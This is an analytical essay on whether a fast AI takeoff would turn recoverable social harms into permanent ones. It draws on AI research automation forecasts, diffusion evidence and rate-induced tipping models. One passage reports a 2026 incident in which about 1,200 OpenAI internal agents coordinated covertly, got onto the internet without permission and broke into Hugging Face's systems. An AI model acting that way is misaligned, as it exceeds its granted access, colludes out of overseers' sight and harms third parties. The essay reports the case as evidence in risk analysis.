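METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but the size of that acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast on the main estimate and about 1.3 times as fast on the estimate that includes other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

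Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of automation, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

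A doubled pace of progress does not show that r is above 1, because progress can speed up simply from people handing more tasks over to AI. Once there are no tasks left to hand over, the returns to research effort determine what happens. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will become explosive, since growth may weaken or strengthen later.

### The latest forecasts

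Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research have changed a lot. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an early detailed model that divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more compute AI would need to go from doing a fifth of them to doing all of them. With the settings he chose, it predicted that AI would be able to do almost everything people can by about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and updating the model's inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's original date is now mainly of historical interest, but later models still divide research into tasks in much the same way.

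METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) put near-complete automation of AI research and development about six years away. The note criticises a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, for relying too heavily in its model on METR's own *time horizon* measure. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one uncertain assumption about how the time horizon grows could move the predicted date at which AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049.

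The AI Futures Project's forecasts were already moving earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, the project added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the settings for all three methods.

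METR's report on Anthropic then changed the outlook considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

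The forecasts from February and November 2026 therefore differ by about five years, although they don't use quite the same milestone. Most of the difference probably reflects new evidence, since METR's note came nine months before its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single reason they changed their minds, so their November forecast isn't independent support for it. Their own model had been badly wrong. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. They offer possible explanations but no firm conclusion about what went wrong.

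Their simpler extrapolations give somewhat later dates than the adjusted model. Extending the trend in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work puts the superhuman researcher in mid-2028, while other methods point to the second half of 2027. Other forecasters have also changed their predictions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but many sceptics remain.

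An early date for automated research doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff. METR's February note covers only the time until automation. When the AI Futures Project released its model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years. Both fall within the range of a fast takeoff, but they are measured from when AI takes over coding, which may happen before it matches people at everything else.

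In August the project changed the model so that developers must train a new system before they can benefit from most software improvements. The change, which is close to Ord's point about generation time, made the very fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for unforeseen delays by giving a 25 percent chance that the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts must take at least six months.

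## Would AI spread through society as fast as it improves?

In a fast takeoff, AI would probably spread through most of society more slowly than it improves, because organisations take years to change how they work. The main exception is products people already use every day. A company can switch users of a chatbot or a feed to a new model overnight, whether or not they asked for it.

Social harm comes from AI systems that are in use, so the factor k by which a takeoff speeds up harm depends on how fast AI spreads as well as how fast it improves.

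Developers already hold some capabilities back. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### Why forecasters disagree

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between when a system with a given ability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes something like productivity or employment. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

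Some of the disagreement is real, though. People who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. More importantly, they argue that a highly capable system could help with its own adoption by learning how a particular firm works and fixing whatever gets in the way. They also argue that competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt it. People who expect slow diffusion reply that regulation, liability, public opposition and the need to build physical infrastructure would cause delays however capable the system was.

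People have taken up AI quickly, but it has had little visible effect on economic statistics so far, and both sides can explain this. Evidence from today's systems also can't settle how much a far more capable system could help its own adoption. Such a system might well overcome technical obstacles, such as the difficulty of connecting AI to a hospital's old records software, but skill alone seems less likely to remove obstacles that come from a lack of permission, such as a law that requires a human judge.

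### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known case for slow diffusion is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so they do expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They describe four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people decide to use the products, and society slowly reorganises around them.

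Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a clear effect on productivity statistics.

Products also improve through use, and when mistakes could cause serious harm, developers can't let many people use an early version. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of trial and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. If they are right, an intelligence explosion would leave k close to one for hospitals and courts,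 at least for some years.

They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That would limit the harm from each conversation, but a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people could still do a lot of harm.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The amplification claim usually assumes that it will, so their argument is least secure in the scenario that the claim is about.

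In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens disputes the essay's historical comparisons and argues that AI could change society slowly and still be unlike any earlier technology. This is a fair point, since the accounts of gradual catastrophe don't depend on AI spreading quickly.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) updates the position. It sorts views of AI by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and many defenders of existing professions take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues say they take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more for how fast society is transformed.

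They also want to test directly whether AI can automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

Their example of a bottleneck is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also ask how regulators and researchers could test drugs faster. But some of the bottlenecks that delay benefits also delay harms, so removing them, even for good reasons, will leave institutions more exposed to later harms from AI.

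### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers adopted AI early, so software shows what can happen after people adopt it. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents, which can prepare a complete change to a program from a short description, came into practical use very quickly in the first half of 2025.

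In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

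| What they counted | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing software, such as reviewing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25. This elasticity is σ in the weak-links model of AI research, and a value so far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for missing reviewers.

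A simplified version of their model shows how tight this limit can be. Let x be the amount of code and h the amount of human effort at the next stage, and give them equal weight. With σ at 0.25, output is

Y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If x and h both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and infinite code raises it by only 26 percent. If σ were 0.61, the main value in Tadepalli's model of AI research, infinite code would nearly triple output. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a seventeenfold increase in code can have such a modest effect.

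Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown on three of them and barely grown on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown on any. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find good ones. The flat usage is mildly reassuring about harm from new products, since a wave of manipulative apps would have to compete for the same limited attention.

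The gap may shrink. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may not reach users for weeks or months, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Better AI could also do more of the reviewing, which would remove the bottleneck rather than just add pressure to it.

### Whole projects

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, because tasks that are easy to grade tend to differ from professional work. The Remote Labor Index partly avoids this problem. It tests AI agents on 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

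The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, the best result was 16.1 percent, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models account for only part of this rise. In the July round, a second AI agent criticised the work and sent it back for correction, and the top model could spend up to $150 on each project. US export controls interrupted that model's test after 218 projects, so a government can sometimes cut off access to a capable system faster than any company can adopt it.

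Even so, the increase is large, and it weakens the argument that AI will spread slowly because it cannot complete real work. The test did not measure whether law, liability and organisation would slow adoption, because no client had to hire an agent, trust it with confidential files or take the blame for its mistakes.

Real workplaces also need work to be done well, not just delivered. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on regular staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, at the three researchers' own organisation, Epoch AI. The best models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. An assistant that gets two thirds of a job right can save a lot of time, but someone still has to find the parts it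 got wrong.

Demand on Upwork seems to be changing more than collapsing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), based on research with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Demand for other projects could still have fallen.

### How much people use it

Many people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference estimated that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The slides estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 of a percentage point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in Denmark that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024.

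These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and use has almost certainly grown since. They show that widespread access came well before deep use, but not how large the gap is now. Economists would also expect small early effects from a technology that later proves transformative, because firms must first spend time and money on training and reorganisation. Productivity may therefore stay flat or even dip before it rises.

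Medicine shows how a high adoption figure can mislead. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes their dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide.

Hospitals can also adopt AI widely without needing fewer staff. The British magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models. Yet it employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would replace them.

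### Updates that reach everyone

The company behind a chatbot or feed can add new capabilities without waiting for each user to choose them. Suppose a new model makes each hour with a chatbot twice as harmful. If the company gives it to every user in one update, total harm doubles that day. If users have to choose the new model and a tenth of them do so in the first year, total harm is only 10 percent higher at the end of that year. In the notation of the amplification claim, the same model gives a k of 2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

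OpenAI's "thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 came with a switcher that chose a model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite the first figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise suggests that much of the delay can disappear once a company changes the default.

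With a single update, a company can also take away something that people have gradually come to rely on. O'Reilly describes a backlash from ChatGPT users after an update removed a "personality" they had grown attached to.

The asymmetry would matter if harms to individual thinking spread through such updates while the benefits that might offset them depended on institutions reorganising first. Some evidence supports this. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and the delusions people call "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, while electrification, hospital AI and air traffic control show how slowly organisations can change. But these observations mostly concern how quickly products reach people and don't compare how fast harms and benefits grow, so the asymmetry is plausible but largely untested.

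It also has exceptions on both sides. Many benefits don't need institutional change. A chatbot can explain a medical letter or help with a tax form on the day someone starts using it, and its maker could update it to favour hints over answers, as the tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial did. Meta's new time limits for teenagers are another default that a company can change for everyone.

Harms to thinking may lag behind improvements in AI, because people change their habits slowly. A student who gets a better chatbot doesn't immediately lose the ability to write essays. Any loss would build up over months as the student skips practice.

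Staff can start using new AI products even when their institution is slow to change. A court clerk can start pasting documents into a chatbot this afternoon, though the court may take ten years to redesign its procedures around AI. Something similar may have happened in the Turkish schools where teachers used AI for their lesson plans. AI could therefore cause harm within an institution years before the institution is ready to use it well.

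Companies are well placed to test the asymmetry. They could introduce a new default in randomly chosen regions first and measure whether users there became worse at unaided work or trusted other people less. Researchers could follow courts, schools and hospitals in the same regions to see when any benefits appeared. A takeoff that lasted only a year might be too short to track those institutions, so the study would have to start before the takeoff did.

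If AI does spread faster among individuals than through institutions, a fast takeoff would speed up some parts of the gradual catastrophe scenarios much more than others. Personal dependence and weakened judgement could grow quickly through products that people already have. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would take longer, because firms and governments would first have to stop needing human work. A takeoff of a year or two could cause that loss only if AI overcame the barriers to institutional change, or if the damage to individuals was severe enough to stop people from recovering once the slower changes arrived.

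## How could speed make a recoverable harm permanent?

Speed could make a recoverable harm permanent if the harm grew so quickly that it disabled the people and institutions that would otherwise have repaired it. Delay alone wouldn't make the harm permanent, since societies often repair damage decades after it happens. There are good reasons to expect a fast takeoff to delay correction, but much weaker reasons to expect it to make correction impossible.

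### The race between harm and correction

The inequality h × T < M assumes that harm builds up by the same amount each year. Some harms might instead feed on themselves. If people stop checking what they read partly because their friends have stopped, for example, the number who have stopped could double again and again. Suppose such a harm doubles every d years, and effective correction begins after a response lag of T years. By then the harm has grown by a factor of

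2^(T/d).

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves:

| Response lag, T | Doubling time, d | Growth before correction begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 years | 2 times |
| 6 years | 1 year | 64 times |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 times |

In the second row, the harm grows six times as fast as in the first and ends up 32 times as large. If it had built up steadily, it would have ended up only six times as large. In the third row, AI also helps people respond six times as fast, and the extra harm disappears. The amount of harm depends only on the ratio of the response lag to the doubling time, and AI could change both the lag and the doubling time.

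The formula assumes that growth never slows, that correction works fully as soon as it begins, and that the lag doesn't depend on how bad things get. The assumption about growth is the least realistic, because many harms have a ceiling, as time spent on an app does. A harm that starts with 2 percent of adults, for instance, can't spread 64-fold, because that would be 128 percent of them.

An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and a harm that spreads from person to person might do the same. Suppose 1 percent of adults are affected at first, and the ratio of affected to unaffected people doubles every d years. The share then reaches about 2 percent in the first row and 39 percent, instead of 64, in the second. The difference is still large, but nothing in the calculation prevents the 39 percent from recovering later.

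### A century in a decade

The second row of the table describes a world in which technology speeds up but people don't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest argument for expecting such a world. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

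"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the years from 1925 to 2025 run ten times as fast. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

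MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a fast takeoff wouldn't speed everything up equally, because people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. If it did, the same history would just happen sooner. They compare the problem to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

This supports the third and fourth steps of the amplification claim, that correction takes time and that a takeoff would outpace it. It gives less support to the fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they aren't arguing that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress, only that it would bring problems of its own. They also expect AI to improve people's reasoning on balance. And Kennedy's 20 minutes depend on someone having already built the missiles and shipped them to Cuba. Where diffusion is slow, people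 would have more time than the comparison implies.

Chan and colleagues look more closely at which defences would fall behind. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both work at AI speed, although defenders may still have to wait for human organisations to act. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself, while people must make, deliver and inject every dose of a vaccine.

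Harms to thinking seem to fall between the two. A company can spread a habit-forming feature in a single update and withdraw it just as quickly. But a student who never learned to write has to learn one essay at a time, and a newspaper may need years to win back readers' trust, so repair looks more like vaccination than a software patch. Chan and colleagues don't discuss such harms, so this is an extension of their argument.

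They also give reasons why society might have more time. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does in everything else, and it could speed up safety research and help people adapt.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre is more pessimistic. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, he argues that most disruption is harmful, especially when it is very rapid, because there are far more ways to make a complex system worse than to make it better. He writes that people could perhaps adapt to many of AI's effects, but "only with much more time".

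Aguirre's argument that there are many ways to go wrong would be decisive if changes were random, but most aren't. People try things, keep what works and drop what doesn't, which is how the factory came to work. This takes time, so his worry is strongest if a takeoff leaves people too little time to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Fewer rounds of trial and error

Suppose a habit of using chatbots does damage that shows up only after a year. Researchers then need at least a year to measure it, because having more AI assistants doesn't make the damage appear sooner. If companies release a new generation of models every two years, people can learn from one generation before the next arrives. But if companies release one every three months, people will be using the fourth successor by the time the first results appear.

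Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argue in *Science* that research on the harms of digital technology is already too slow to hold companies to account. Products change every day or week and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before researchers finish it, according to the University of Cambridge. This is the judgement of two researchers in the field rather than a measurement of how often studies go out of date, but the experiments on chatbots fit it. The Turkish mathematics trial, for example, used GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

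Some old results may well hold for later models, such as the Turkish trial's finding that giving students hints works better than giving them answers. Old results would be less useful if each generation of AI caused harm in a new way, as a shift from chatbots to lifelike companions might. People could then be protecting students from a product that few of them still used.

A takeoff also ends. If products change wildly for two years and then settle down, researchers can study the ones that remain. Losing several rounds of trial and error therefore increases the harm and delays its correction, but the harm becomes permanent only if people make a mistake in the meantime that they can't undo.

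### Harm to those who do the repairing

So far we have assumed that the response lag is a fixed number of years. But courts, journalists and scientists do much of the correcting, and they may work more slowly if the harm also affects them. This could matter more than anything else in the argument, as an invented example shows.

In the society that loses public trust, measured on a 100-point scale, correction would take four years at first. But each lost point makes people harder to convince, which delays correction by another fifth of a year.

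- If the society loses one point a year, correction begins after five years, when it has lost five points.
- If it loses four points a year, correction begins after 20 years, when it has lost 80.
- If it loses five points a year, correction never begins. Each year of harm adds a whole year of delay, so correction is always four years away.

Here slow and fast harms do the same kind of damage, but only the slow one is recoverable, which is the result the amplification claim needs. The critical speed, above which the harm becomes permanent, is one divided by the delay that each lost point causes. Nobody has measured that delay for any real institution. It could be negative, because a sudden, obvious loss of trust might frighten a government into acting sooner, in which case speed would help.

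Orben and Matias describe a similar loop. Technology companies leave safety research to outside scientists, who lack money and data, so the evidence comes late. This weakens governments' ability to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. If this is right, the system for correcting harms stays weak. But it is weak because scientists lack money and data, and there is no sign that feeds or chatbots have made them worse at science. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens the institutions themselves, but they do not measure the effect.

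MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two ways in which AI could damage a society's judgement. It could make skilful persuasion in favour of falsehoods cheap. It could also make people too wary, because those who know that AI can be used to argue for anything may reject good arguments as well as bad ones. In that case, a society could fail to correct a harm even if hardly anyone believed a lie, because people could not be convinced of the truth.

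There is also evidence that AI can help repair the damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But they worry that AI able to disrupt a society's reasoning could arrive before AI that can help govern the effects, and a good deal may depend on that order.

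### The same fault everywhere

When many institutions rely on the same few models, one fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose ten countries each adopt an AI tutor for their schools, and any tutor has a one in ten chance of a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. If the countries choose ten different tutors with unrelated flaws, on average one country will have a flawed tutor, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If they all choose the same tutor, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten will have a flawed tutor rises to one in ten.

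Even when the average harm is the same, harm that reaches every country at once leaves no unharmed country to help the others or show them what they have lost. If schools adopt an AI tutor slowly, researchers can compare early and late adopters and see that students without the tutor write better. If every school adopts it within a few months, researchers lose that comparison and could blame a general decline in writing on the students rather than the tutor.

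Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests, began to coordinate through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that a thousand agents may provide much less protection against error than a thousand separate people would. However, it isn't a clean example of copies sharing a flaw, because the agents were communicating, and it has little to do with gradual harm.

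A shared fault is also easier to fix, because the company can correct one model and every user gets the correction the same day. Relying on a few models could therefore shorten the response lag for the fault itself, but it wouldn't help students who have already missed two years of practice. Those students could still learn to write afterwards, so a shared fault would cause permanent harm only in combination with some other mechanism.

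### Losing the human fallback

People can switch off a harmful system only if they can manage without it. Aguirre expects people to become almost totally dependent on AI intellectually, losing their understanding of important systems because they rely on machines they can't fully comprehend. Once that happened, they might keep using a harmful system because stopping would be worse.

The colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence on whether individual doctors lose skills in this way. Whole professions lose skills much more slowly, so a fast takeoff might be less dangerous than a slow one in this respect. If careers last 30 years and a profession suddenly stops training newcomers, about 7 percent of the people who knew the job will have retired after two years, and half after 15. At the end of a short takeoff, nearly everyone who could run a court or a newspaper without AI would still be there,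 perhaps out of practice but able to teach others.

Dependence on AI is more worrying for tasks that people never knew how to do. In a fast takeoff, AI might build software, factories and financial arrangements that no person had ever understood, so there would be no retired experts to ask for help. Chan and colleagues see this danger in AI research itself, where people lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix faults as they do less of the work.

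People might still be able to give up such systems while the older methods exist, but it would be expensive, and more so each year as they came to depend on the systems for food, medicine or income. The older methods may outlast a takeoff of only a year or two, but people could let them disappear in the decade afterwards.

### Thresholds that depend on speed

Some systems can survive a large change if it comes slowly, but not if it comes quickly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) gave an early detailed account of this in work on the climate. It distinguished three ways a system can suddenly leave its normal state: conditions may pass a critical level, a random disturbance may push the system out of that state, or conditions may change faster than the system can follow. The last is called *rate-induced tipping*, and it can happen even if conditions never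 pass a critical level.

*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) describes a ball resting in a valley beside a hill. If the whole landscape slides sideways slowly, the ball stays in the valley and moves with it. If the landscape slides fast enough, the ball is left behind on the far side of the hilltop and rolls away, even though the valley is as deep as before.

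Their most down-to-earth example is a near-blackout in England in 1990. Grid managers had prepared for high demand after a football semi-final, when millions of people would get up from their televisions, but they had not foreseen extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose so sharply that controllers hardly had time to react. The grid could have supplied that much power, but the speed of the increase nearly caused a blackout.

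The simplest model, from Ashwin and colleagues, needs only three numbers. Changing conditions move the system's resting point at a speed v. The system closes the gap between itself and the resting point at a rate a. If the gap ever exceeds a distance L, the system tips. When v is constant, the gap grows towards v/a and stays there, so a long-lasting change is safe if

v < a × L.

Suppose that a is 0.5 per year and L is 5. If conditions move by one unit a year, the system trails them by at most two units and is never in danger. If they move by three units a year, the gap grows towards six units and passes the limit of five after about three years and seven months. By then conditions have moved by nearly 11 units, a change that would have done no damage at one unit a year.

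A short takeoff might not be enough to tip the system. With the same numbers, if the faster change stopped after two years, the gap would have reached only 3.8, and the system would catch up. Conditions would have to move by almost four units a year to tip it within two years. If they moved by less than five units in total, the system would not tip at any speed. Better adaptation helps as much as slower change. Doubling a to 1 would make three units a year safe indefinitely.

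### Has anyone applied this to society?

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, come closest. They model a system, which could be a coral reef or a government, that works best under the conditions it is used to. Let E be the actual conditions, ε the conditions the system is adapted to, and x its health. Then

dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − ε)²,

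dε/dt = a(E − ε).

The second equation describes how the system gradually adapts to new conditions. Under the first, the system has a stable healthy state only while the gap between E and ε is less than 1. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the gap again settles at v/a, so a system that starts out healthy can keep up if v is less than a, but eventually collapses if v is greater.

They then connect many such systems so that each helps its neighbours adapt until it collapses. In an example with ten systems, the average a is 1 and conditions change at a speed of 0.7. A single system with an a of 1 could keep up with that indefinitely, but the connected systems collapse one after another. Those with few connections collapse first because they get the least help, and the better-connected systems then lose the help those neighbours gave. This models mathematically what happens when harm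 reaches those who do the repairing, and it suggests that a society could be more fragile than its average institution.

Vasconcelos and colleagues list AI outpacing governance as a possible case of rate-induced tipping, along with financial crises and the spread of opinion online. But they haven't fitted their equations to data on any society, and they acknowledge that such data are scarce. They also assume that connections only help, though connections can also spread trouble. For AI and gradual harm, rate-induced tipping is therefore an analogy with some useful mathematics.

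*Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (Gros, 2017) models a democracy whose institutions respond to what voters wanted about four years earlier, because elections and decisions take time. It is a bit like a shower that takes a minute to respond to the tap. If you adjust the tap gently, the temperature settles, but if you react strongly to every change, it keeps swinging between too hot and too cold. Gros estimates that democracies could become unstable once voters' political values change over less than 7 to 15 months.

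*Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) found that cultural change, at least in popular music, has been getting faster, and a takeoff could presumably make opinions change faster still. But an unstable democracy in Gros's model swings back and forth rather than collapsing, and each full cycle takes about 24 years in one of his simulations. Even well short of the threshold for instability, recovery from a shock can take around three decades. Such harm would last a very long time, but the model contains no state from which society can't return. Gros also represents a whole electorate with one number, so his estimate in months deserves little confidence.

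There may be no single critical speed. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023) points out that many interacting causes drive social systems, which makes thresholds hard to isolate. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) adds that when a system fluctuates instead of resting in one state, the critical speed can become blurred, and faster change isn't always more dangerous. Societies fluctuate a great deal, so AI probably has a range of speeds with varying degrees of risk rather than one safe speed limit.

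Ritchie and colleagues also warn that reversing a change too quickly can cause tipping. If hospitals had reorganised all their work around AI, an overnight ban might do more damage than a gradual withdrawal. But in some of their models, only a quick reversal saves the system. A government therefore can't use the analogy to decide whether to withdraw AI quickly or slowly.

### Who could restart a society?

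In a model of this kind, "irreversible" tipping means that the system won't return to its old state by itself. An electricity grid doesn't recover from a blackout by itself either, but engineers can restart it. A society's loss is permanent only if something prevents people from restoring its courts, schools and press, even generations later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a harm could become permanent through what they call value lock-in. Unlike human soldiers and officials, an automated army and bureaucracy could remain loyal to a regime indefinitely, and AI could preserve the regime's values exactly. The regime would then be able to stop people who wanted to repair the society.

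People might not be able to use superintelligent AI to repair the damage from a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems for later systems to solve. But a group might seize power with AI of only moderate ability, and it would then control the more advanced systems that could have helped to undo the damage.

Gradual harm could contribute by weakening the institutions that might stop such a seizure, as Bales suggests. But the loss would last because of the automated army and police, which could have the same effect even in a country whose courts and newspapers had been healthy.

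## Are gradual harms catastrophic in kind, or only bad?

The gradual harms that researchers have measured so far are bad but not catastrophic in kind, because people could still recover from them. Losing political power could be different, because whoever gained it might be able to stop others from taking it back.

The distinction affects which dangers people should work on first. After an ordinary disaster, people can find out what went wrong and do better next time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that nobody can do this after an existential catastrophe, so some researchers prioritize even very unlikely ones.

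### Must a catastrophe be sudden?

In ordinary speech a catastrophe is an event, and slow harms aren't events. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this view in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he reserves "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when added together. He adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the point at which humanity failed. By this definition, a decades-long decline in attention and trust could never qualify, however badly it ended.

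Kasirzadeh defines existential risk by its outcome and argues that many smaller disruptions could produce that outcome, just as one abrupt event could. She also cites Ord's comparison of nuclear weapons with climate change, which he describes as a gradual, continuous process.

Most other definitions support her. Ord's formal definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't mention speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into several classes in 2002. According to *Existential risk*, an online reference page, his "bangs" cover relatively sudden extinction, while his "crunches" include cases where humanity uses up its resources and survives but can never develop further.

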